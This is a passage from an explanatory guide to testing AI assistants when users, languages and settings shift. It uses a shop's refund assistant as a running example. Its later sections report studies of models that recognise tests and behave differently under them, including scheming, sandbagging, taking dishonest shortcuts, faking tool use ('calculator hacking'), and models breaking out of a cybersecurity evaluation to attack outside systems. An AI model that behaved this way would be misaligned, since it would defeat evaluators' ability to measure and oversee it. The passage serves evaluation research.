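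The weeks after access resumed come closer to confirming that the repairs worked, since they presumably included tasks that nobody had used to design the repairs. OpenAI also reports that improving on the incident-based evaluations led to safer behaviour in use. A new evaluation needs evidence of that connection, but OpenAI gives no figures for it.

The blogger thezvi praises OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the account, but reasonably warns that repeatedly patching individual incidents may leave the underlying problem unfixed. Testers can check for this by keeping one whole kind of incident out of development and using it only in the final test, as with the shop's policy changes.

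### Do old scores predict new settings?

The three cases may make old scores look less useful than they are, because systems that go wrong in a new setting attract more attention than systems that move without trouble. Studies that compare many models on the same pair of datasets give a fairer picture.

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known evidence that old scores carry over. It compares image models' accuracy on data like their training data with their accuracy on data from a different source. The new data included fresh photographs of familiar kinds of object, satellite images from different places and times, and wildlife pictures from new cameras. In many comparisons, the models fell close to a straight line when the researchers plotted the two accuracies against each other on rescaled axes. Models that did better on the old data also did better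 on the new data, although accuracy often dropped. The relationship was weaker for some artificially distorted images and for tissue slides from different hospitals.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The classifiers scored nearly the same on the standard test, but their accuracy varied much more on some distorted images. Models for detecting eye disease also performed differently from one another on images from a camera type missing from their training data.

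Both findings can be true because they concern different comparisons. Miller's team compared models with a wide range of scores, whereas D'Amour's team compared models with almost the same score. Suppose each model loses 15 points in a new setting, plus or minus a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the old scores have a standard deviation of s, the correlation between old and new scores is

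r = s / √(s² + 2²)

When s is 10, r is 0.98, so the old scores would separate strong models from weak ones very well. When s is 1, as it might be for a few leading models, r is only 0.45. Two models that both scored 90% in the old setting would each be expected to score 75% in the new one, but either could plausibly score from 71% to 79%.

The second version of the sepsis model did better than the first on the same patients at all four health systems, where the first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. A hospital could therefore have used results from elsewhere to choose between the versions, but it still needed data from its own patients to set the threshold and estimate the number of false alarms.

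Recent results for language models are similarly mixed. In the delusion tests by Kirgis and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 outperformed ChatGPT-4o by much less in the chat window than through the API. On the simulated phone in Gaia2, GPT-5 did well on tasks that required long series of actions but not on tasks with deadlines. The safety benchmarks that Desai and colleagues compared often ranked the same models differently.

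Miller's result mostly concerned the same task with data from a new source. The last two studies compare different kinds of task, so they don't contradict it. Together, these results suggest that an old score is most useful when only the source of the cases changes, and least useful when the outcome, task length or amount of human help also changes. The shop could reasonably use published scores to choose three models for a trial at a sister shop with similar rules. If it wants to remove staff review, it needs results from runs without that review, however good the published scores are.

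The shop can also check how well old scores predict its own results by running several models of clearly different ability on both its old test and 200 requests from the sister shop. If the models rank in the same order on both and each scores about five points lower on the requests, the old test is probably good enough to reject weak candidates there in future. The shop should still test the chosen model on new local requests, including enough from day 15 to day 30 to show whether it follows the refund window.

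## Test after a shift in user population

In the third change, the shop opens the assistant to Spanish-speaking customers. Even if the refund rule, model and tools stay the same and the assistant handles each kind of request as well as it did last month, the share of customers who get a wrong decision can more than double, because the new customers change the mix of requests.

### An average over the wrong mix

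Suppose the shop tests 900 requests in English and 100 in Spanish. The assistant gets 9 of the English requests wrong (1%) and 8 of the Spanish ones (8%), for an overall failure rate of 1.7%. If half of next month's requests are in Spanish, the shop should expect 4.5% instead:

expected failure rate = Σ_g q_g × e_g = 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 8% = 4.5%

Here e_g is the failure rate for group g in the test, and q_g is that group's share of future requests. Statisticians call this calculation reweighting. Both averages are within the shop's 5% failure limit, so the assistant passes either way, although it would fail on the Spanish requests alone. The shop therefore needs a threshold for each group as well as for the total.

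Nobody knows next month's mix exactly, so it helps to calculate the expected rate for several possible mixes. If 30% of requests are in Spanish, the expected rate is 3.1%. It goes above 5% once the Spanish share passes 57%. The shop can check its logs for that share without grading replies.

An average can also make an improvement look like a decline. Say an engineer reduces the failure rate to 0.8% in English and 6% in Spanish, in the same month that the Spanish share rises from 10% to 50%. The overall rate doubles, from 1.7% to 3.4%, and a manager who sees only that figure might undo a repair that helped both groups.

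Reweighting has a cost in precision. To match an even mix, each case gets a weight equal to its group's future share divided by its share of the test, which is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for an English case and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a Spanish one. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²) ≈ 360

The reweighted estimate is therefore about as precise as one from 360 requests drawn from the new mix, not 1,000. Even 360 is optimistic, because the formula doesn't account for which group the failures come from. Most of the expected failures come from the group with the fewest cases, so the precision is closer to that of 230 random requests. The 95% margin around the 4.5% estimate is about 2.7 points either way. Another 400 Spanish cases would cut the margin to about 1.2 points, while another 400 English cases would barely change it.

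### When reweighting fails

Reweighting can't help with a group the test left out, such as new customers who write in Portuguese. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about tasks missing from product experiments.

Reweighting also fails if people within a group differ in ways that nobody recorded. The shop's staff might have written its 100 Spanish cases by translating English ones that all included an order number. Suppose half of the real Spanish-speaking customers leave out the order number, and the assistant fails on 20% of their requests. The true Spanish failure rate is then 14%, and the rate for an even mix is 7.5% instead of 4.5%. Reweighting can't correct this error because every Spanish case in the test includes an order number.

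"English" can be too broad a category as well, because some of the new customers will write in non-fluent English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested how this affects the answers people get. They took real chatbot requests written in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a model translate each one into English at several levels of fluency. They then gave a sample of 5,000 translations to 34 open-weight models.

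Less fluent requests generally got worse answers. The researchers rated requests from 1 to 4 on qualities such as vocabulary and spelling, and a one-point increase in one of these ratings was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale. For comparison, a model ten times larger gave answers about 0.21 points better. The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but they tended to match a request's level of organisation and vocabulary, so someone who writes a poorly organised request for a polished letter may get a less polished one.

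Each of these qualities had a small effect on its own, and one of them was how fully the request developed its content. A request with less content gives a model less information in any language. In a further analysis of pairs with similar meanings, content, vocabulary and spelling still mattered, but better grammar went with slightly worse answers. The model that graded the answers agreed only moderately with two human graders (a correlation of 0.55). The shop shouldn't use these figures to predict its own failure rate, but they give it good reason to record fluency as well as language and to include some awkwardly written English requests in its test.

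### Members of the public with a medical chatbot

These calculations all assume that the test messages resemble what people will write. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go wrong when real people replace prepared text. The randomised study examined whether language models help the public decide what to do about a medical problem.

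Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website. Each group supplied 600 responses.

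| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly better than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with a model. If a third of the people with a model named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

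Information was lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% when they were given the scenario directly, so people had often not told them enough. Of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with an incomplete description, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Many participants then failed to pick the right suggestion from those the model made. The models also made mistakes. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

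Some of the gap might come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any listed condition was relevant. This favours longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But GPT-4o and Command R+ alone also did significantly better than any group of people using a model at choosing the course of action, where each answer was a single choice from five options.

### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

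Bean and colleagues checked whether tests that are easier to run would have revealed the problem in advance. They first tested the models on 236 medical exam questions from the MedQA benchmark that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. The models typically reached the 60% needed to pass, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic while people using it scored below 20% on the same topic.

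They then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. It received the scenario with an instruction to use everyday language and no medical knowledge, and talked to each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results.

A test that is too easy can still be useful if it shows which cases are hard, but the simulation hardly did that either. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another for choosing the right course of action, people scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated patients' scores and people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, simulated patients either always or never chose the right course of action, whereas people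 given the same scenario varied.

The lack of variety makes sense because ten conversations with GPT-4o are more like ten attempts by one patient than one attempt by each of ten patients. GPT-4o was probably also better than most people at reporting the important symptoms and recognising a good suggestion, since instructing a model to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. The study did not test these explanations separately.

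The data come from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. The participants also only imagined being ill. These limitations don't justify assuming that a simulation with a newer model would match real users. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with people before any public release in healthcare.

Such a test would be inexpensive for the shop. It could recruit 60 Spanish speakers, give each an invented order and a reason for returning it, and let them write in their own words. A randomly chosen half would use the assistant, and the rest would use the shop's existing email service. Besides checking the refund, the shop should ask each person afterwards what the decision was, because a customer who mistakes a correct refusal for an approval will cause trouble later. Sixty people are too few to measure a low failure rate, but enough to find out what customers commonly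 leave out. The shop can then write more test cases with the same omissions.

### The same model with different groups

A model can also treat groups differently when their requests are equivalent. In the largest joint effort to measure this across languages, an international network of AI safety institutes and similar government bodies tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions). Native speakers translated the prompts or checked machine translations, and people reviewed the answers.

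On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, meaning relevant and safe. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points. Some categories showed larger differences. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest, with at least one model giving acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages, and one scored about 14 points lower in English than in its best language. A shop that tested only the language it expected to be weakest could therefore miss a problem in English.

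The network's main results come from only one run in each language, and the two models it tested are now old. The finding most likely to remain true is that the size and even the direction of the gap depended on the type of request. A single "Spanish penalty" would therefore be a poor summary of the shop's results too.

Other experiments keep the language fixed and change what the model is told about the user. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions for less educated non-native speakers, compared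 with 3.6% without a biography. The researchers acknowledge that their mostly machine-written biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the effect, and all three models are from 2024 or earlier. The shop can still use the method in its invariance tests by varying the customer's background as well as the name.

Treating all users identically can also be a problem. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another model grade its safety on a seven-point scale. The same answers scored about 5 when the grader had no information about the user, but about 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable, for example because of low income, illness and isolation together. Including some of this background in the user's question narrowed the gap but did not close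 it.

The researchers did not check the grader against human experts, so the size of the drop is uncertain. A grader that has just read about someone's difficulties might also judge any advice more cautiously. But the point holds for much simpler systems. If the assistant tells every customer with a damaged kettle to phone the shop, and nobody who answers the phone speaks Spanish, the reply helps other customers but not those who speak only Spanish.

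### Does a case measure the same thing in both languages?

Before concluding that the assistant is worse in Spanish, the shop has to check that its Spanish cases measure what the English ones do. Psychometricians, who study educational and psychological tests, call this property measurement invariance. A test item has it if

P(correct | skill, group) = P(correct | skill)

An item shows differential item functioning if test takers with the same skill but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. To check for this, analysts match test takers from two groups on skill, usually by total score, and compare their results on each item. A gap between the groups' average scores is not enough to establish differential item functioning, because the groups may differ in skill.

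The shop can adapt the idea by treating the English and Spanish versions of its cases as the two groups. It runs several assistants of different ability on every case in both languages. If accuracy is about 7 points lower in Spanish on most cases but falls from 95% to 20% on one, someone should look closely at that case.

A failure on Spanish requests might turn out to be a translation problem. On day 14, an English-speaking customer writes that the kettle arrived "two weeks ago". A Spanish-speaking customer would usually write "hace quince días", literally "fifteen days ago". An assistant that relies on the customer's words without opening the order record would approve the English request and decline the Spanish one. It would be letting Spanish-speaking customers down, but its mistake is failing to check the order. The English case can't reveal that mistake because the customer's wording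 gives the correct date. A fair comparison needs an English request with an equally misleading date.

The network met a similar problem in its Cantonese test. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The evaluators judged answers from the position of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. Helping was therefore no longer wrong, and the prompt, though accurately translated, no longer tested whether a model would help with infringement. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture, but accept that this makes it hard to keep the versions equivalent.

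Comparing cases with each other can't detect a fault that affects all of them equally, such as a grader that is weaker in one language. Suppose the assistant's politeness is unacceptable in 4% of English replies and 6% of Spanish ones, and the grader catches 95% of the bad replies in English but only 60% in Spanish. The measured rates will be 3.8% and 3.6%, which hides the real gap between the languages.

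In the network's exercise, human reviewers disagreed with the AI grader on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu ones and 8.3% of French ones, and the rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the grader accepted it. The network would have overestimated its grader's accuracy if it had graded a sample by hand only in English.

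Jain and Chopra (2026), in *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, used translation to check for this kind of bias. They put 20 everyday requests for advice to five small and medium-sized models in six languages, and an AI grader gave lower scores to answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew. They then translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, which suggests that the Hindi answers really were worse.

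Jain and Chopra conclude that the language of an answer did not affect its score, but this comparison alone doesn't show that. The grader could be somewhat harsh on Hindi, and the Hindi answers could also be worse. Comparing each answer's score before and after translation would separate the effect of language from that of quality, if the translation did not change the answer's quality. The shop could translate 50 replies in each direction and have a bilingual employee grade the same replies without seeing the AI grader's scores.

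### Users who change

People may behave differently in a system's second month than in its second week, partly because of the system itself. In an example from Chou and colleagues, people use a coding assistant for routine debugging during a two-week trial. After release, they start using it to move whole programs from one technology to another, a task the trial didn't cover. Some people get better at writing requests, while others have a bad early experience and never come back, even if the system improves.

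Refund customers can also learn which claims the assistant accepts. Suppose 1% of requests during the trial include an unsupported claim that the parcel arrived late, and the assistant wrongly accepts a fifth of those claims. These errors add 0.2 percentage points to its failure rate. If word spreads that the claim works and it starts appearing in 15% of requests, the errors add 3 points, although the assistant is no worse at judging any single claim.

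The failure rate can fall because customers give up on the assistant. If enough Spanish-speaking customers stop using it that their share of requests falls from 50% to 30%, the expected failure rate drops from 4.5% to 3.1% even though the assistant hasn't improved. The shop should therefore count how many customers in each group abandon a conversation and how many switch to email, as well as the assistant's mistakes.

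Customers may not notice the mistakes, either. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 24 students new to machine learning used two chatbots to help them repair faulty models. One chatbot tended to confirm the students' misconceptions, and the other corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, yet they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% noticed no difference between them. The sample is small, and the researchers designed one chatbot to agree with mistakes, but the result is a reason not to treat good ratings as proof of correct answers. A customer may likewise accept a wrongful refusal and thank the assistant.

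A longer trial helps only if the shop compares early use with later use. It can sample requests from each group in the first week and again in the eighth, grade both samples by the same rules, and separate new customers from returning ones. If returning customers' requests have changed between the samples but new customers' requests have not, people are probably adjusting to the assistant. The shop should then add the new kinds of request to its test before a staged release brings in the next group of users.

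## Check whether behaviour under test matches behaviour in use

Even well-chosen matched pairs, regression sets and Spanish cases can mislead the shop if the assistant handles a request differently in a test than when a customer sends it. One possible cause is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. Suppose the assistant declines nearly every day-20 request in the test copy but approves one in ten of those sent by customers. More runs in the test copy would not reveal the difference.

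Models have been fairly good at recognising tests for some time. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports a 2025 experiment in which Needham and colleagues asked nine models to classify 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. All nine models answered "test" too often. But a model can recognise a test and still behave as it would in use, so the shop has to compare the assistant's decisions under test and in use.

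### The gap between two rates

The gap is the share of right decisions under test minus the share of right decisions on matching cases in use:

gap = S_test − S_use

A positive gap means the test makes the assistant look better than it is. Suppose the assistant correctly handles 98% of 300 requests from day 15 to day 30 in the test copy, and 90% of 300 matching requests from customers. The gap is 8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of about 3.7 points either way.

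Differences other than test recognition may explain some or all of such a gap. Customers may describe their purchases less clearly than the shop's staff do, or the grader may be less accurate on live conversations. The test copy may also lack a safeguard that the live system has, which would make the assistant look worse in the test. OpenAI found a very large gap of this kind after its models broke out of a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face's systems. IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in such evaluations fell more than 100-fold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt.

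The shop can narrow down the cause by sending the same requests through both settings. Staff could place 40 real orders under ordinary names, ask for refunds through the website, and enter the same messages and order details in the test copy. Forty requests would reveal only a large gap between behaviour in the two settings, but differences in wording or order details could not explain that gap.

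### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a quantity for this stricter comparison, which they proposed in May:

ED = P_T − P_D

P_T is the rate of a behaviour when a task comes in a test-like context, and P_D is its rate when the same task comes in a context like ordinary use. Both rates must use the same scoring rule. A model has a separate ED for each behaviour, so it might be equally accurate in both contexts but more honest in one of them.

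The definition doesn't require the model to detect that it is being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute in which measured sycophancy differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was a question. A difference like that can mislead an evaluator even if the model doesn't detect the test.

They also prove that an average score cannot reveal the ED. For example, one assistant might decide every request correctly in test-like contexts and none in ordinary ones, while another gets half right in both. Over an equal mix of contexts, both average 50%, but the ED is 100 points for the first and zero for the second. Most evaluations would be even less able to detect the difference, because they contain no ordinary-use cases.

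A known ED affects different kinds of claim differently. If the assistant declines a day-20 request in a test, the shop can still claim that the assistant is able to decline such requests. A claim about how often it does so in use becomes weaker, and a claim that a rate stays below some limit can be false. In an invented example from the paper, a model schemes (covertly pursues its own aims) in 5% of test cases, and the developer claims a rate of at most 10% in use. If testing suppresses the behaviour by 20 points, the ED is −20 and the rate in use is 5 − (−20) = 25%, above the claimed limit. If nobody can construct a fair ordinary-use version of the task, Vishwarupe and colleagues leave the claim undetermined.

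The ED is a simple subtraction, and a team that can already measure the rate in use does not need it. It would be most useful before a release, when the team has only test results for the new version and could adjust them by the gap it measured on the old one. This adjustment assumes the gap stays the same between versions, which it may not. The paper presents no new measurements and applies the framework to incidents that AI companies had already published.

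### Six models that did worse under test

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite of the usual fear that a model behaves well when it knows someone is watching and worse afterwards. Their study, which OpenAI published on 3 November, concerns how agents respond when they meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task.

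Six models' success rates in a safety evaluation were compared with their success rates on production decisions that tested a comparable distinction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the evaluation tested whether agents respect warnings, and that the production cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. All six models succeeded less often in the evaluation than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

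The models also voiced a suspicion of being under test far more often in the evaluation, doing so in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases. An experiment by Hsu and Arnesen suggests that their worse behaviour in the evaluation may have come from what they believed it measured, rather than from recognising it as a test. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its performance. Its performance did change substantially when it was told what the evaluation measured, and the right objective and a wrong one moved the results in opposite directions.

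The agents' guesses about what was being tested fit this pattern. According to Infobae, agents succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly inferred that the objective was to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of those in which they thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. An agent that suspects a warning is a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. That would be right in an injection test, but this test required agents to respect warnings.

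If the models had inferred the right objective on every attempt and succeeded 61.3% of the time, overall success would have risen by about 15 points from 46.1%. That is more than the smallest gap but less than half of the largest. Wrong guesses may therefore explain only part of the difference, although Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often stated an incorrect objective.

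The shop could have the same problem with its customer-protest cases. In the version with a confirmed late delivery, the assistant may assume it is being tested on whether customers can talk it out of the policy, and refuse a refund that it would grant to a real customer. The shop would then record a failure to handle late deliveries, when the assistant had misjudged the purpose of the test.

Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that they matched test and production cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample. All six models come from one company. Evaluators also tend to choose situations that provoke mistakes, so the test warnings may have been harder to handle than those that programmers' agents normally encounter. The experiment with stated objectives can't rule this out, because it changed the evaluation but left the production cases as they were.

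The test was still useful for comparing models. In a December account of how it measures alignment (whether models behave as intended), OpenAI reports that models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in production. As with the image models tested on data from a new source, the models' ranking carried over better than their scores.

### Models that did better under test

Other experiments have found the gap people usually worry about, in which models behave better when they think they are being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained models not to scheme and then changed how much the models reasoned about being in a test. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, covert behaviour rose when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and fell when they introduced it. The training had reduced covert behaviour but had also made the models more aware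 of their situation, so part of the improvement may have depended on the models knowing they were being tested.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that points to the same conclusion. Researchers suppressed internal features associated with content that seemed fake or suspicious, and the model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that awareness of being tested had been limiting its misbehaviour, but doesn't prove it, because suppressing those features could have disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning.

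The size of the effect can also change quickly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut without the sentence | Took it with the sentence |
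|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A developer who used the effect measured on Fable 5.1 to correct the results for Fable 5.2 would have been badly wrong. peralice calls the findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work on a single environment and one change to the prompt. The findings don't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen, who found no significant effect from merely announcing an evaluation. The sentence given to Fable also said that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the objective.

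Some models behave worse when they expect a grade. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, including some that encouraged cheating. The model still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. If a model has learned that cheating earns good grades, a visible grader may encourage the misbehaviour that the test is supposed to measure.

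Because the gap can go in either direction, the shop can't apply a standard correction to its test results. Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor substitute for measuring the gap, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of models' internal activity that found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, 16% of problems in a test of destructive coding and under 1% of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 said it suspected a test in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. The tests differ, so these percentages are not strictly comparable.

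Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect. Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. If a model may be sandbagging, a low score on a test for a dangerous ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

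### Forecasts from past conversations

OpenAI has tried to reduce the gap with deployment simulation, in which a new model continues conversations that people had with an earlier one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), which OpenAI released in June 2026, describes the method's five steps.

1. Sample past conversations. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent traffic, keep each conversation up to that message and discard what followed.
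2. Regenerate the next reply. The new model answers in a setting as close to production as possible.
3. Audit the replies. An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Freeze the forecast. The researchers add any new kinds to their list, fix a grading procedure for each one, and record how often it appears. That rate is the forecast.
5. Check it after release. They apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

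The last step turns the evaluation into a prediction that can be proved wrong, which gives the developer a record for judging how far to trust the next evaluation. The shop could do the same by forecasting how often its new model will wrongly approve a refund, then checking a sample of live decisions a month after release.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the production results, though they had updated the method after the model's release. They studied the three earlier releases in hindsight.

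One rival method, "Challenging Prompts", used real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods gave predictions for 13 categories whose production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%), which is about the rate expected from guessing.

Thirteen cases are too few to settle the comparison. By McNemar's test, the paired test for comparing model versions, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, or about 12% if the simulation's one mistake was on a case that Challenging Prompts got right. The simulation's accuracy was 84% when the researchers included large changes in categories that Challenging Prompts didn't cover.

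The other rival method used the previous model's rate of each misbehaviour as its forecast. Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that the simulation would beat this baseline, but overall it did not. The table shows how often the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 was the closer one.

| Categories | Simulation closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 |
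| Rate changed by less | 3 of 9 |

GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so a prediction of "no change" was hard to beat. The simulation's advantage on larger changes is encouraging, because developers most want to know about those. But nobody knows before a release which categories will change most, so developers can't use the simulation only where it works best.

Forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated across 60 combinations of category and release (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But some misbehaviours are roughly 100 times as common as others, so a method that only identified the common ones would probably also show a high correlation.

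### Where the forecasts went wrong

A simulation can reveal a problem and still badly underestimate how common it will be. The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Yet an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed the behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

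To locate the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on two sets of conversations, one from users of GPT-5.2 and one from its own users after release. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the rate of misbehaviour on the old conversations, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate on its own, and r(5.4) for the actual rate in production. The ratio of forecast to actual rate then splits into two parts:

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

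The first bracket compares old and new conversations in the same simulator, so it measures the effect of changes in what people ask. The second compares the simulator with production. For example, if old conversations made a behaviour look 1.5 times as common as it really is and the simulator made it look half as common, the two errors would partly cancel and the forecast would be 0.75 times the true rate.

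Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that differed from the production system. They have since fixed that software but did not repeat the GPT-5.4 forecast with it, so the improvement has yet to be shown on a later release.

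Tool results are harder to reproduce because they depend on the state of the outside world. If the shop replays a refund request from March against today's order database, the record may show it has already paid the refund, and the assistant will refuse for a reason that did not exist in March. The shop would need the order record as it stood when the customer wrote.

For programming agents, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave the simulator the original conversation, the matching version of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. When the simulator had none of these, a model trying to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had all of them, the model chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

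Simulated chat conversations also produced far less evaluation awareness than ordinary tests. These are the results for GPT-5.2. Metagaming means reasoning about grading or oversight rather than the task.

| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, when asked, calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Metagaming in the model's reasoning | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

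These rates may not hold for later models. OpenAI found that metagaming increased during parts of the capabilities training for o3 and later models. In November 2026, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI also warns that a model may recognise a simulation built from a real task if the simulated tools behave inconsistently. Evaluators therefore need to recheck their simulators with each new generation of models.

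### A version with public conversations

Outside evaluators usually can't obtain a company's private conversations. OpenAI argues that governments, safety organisations and independent researchers also need ways to see how models behave in realistic conditions. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants had agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT.

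GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote the final reply in 100,000 of these WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but an evaluator who relied on them would choose the wrong model in more than a third of comparisons.

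An outside evaluator often can't read a model's private reasoning. For categories such as deceiving the user, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' because the conversations took place on ChatGPT.

The shop could screen models with a public collection of chatbot conversations before it has any of its own. But few people ask a general chatbot for a refund on a kettle, so the results would be better evidence of how a model treats people in general than of how it applies the shop's rules.

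### A new model in the old environment

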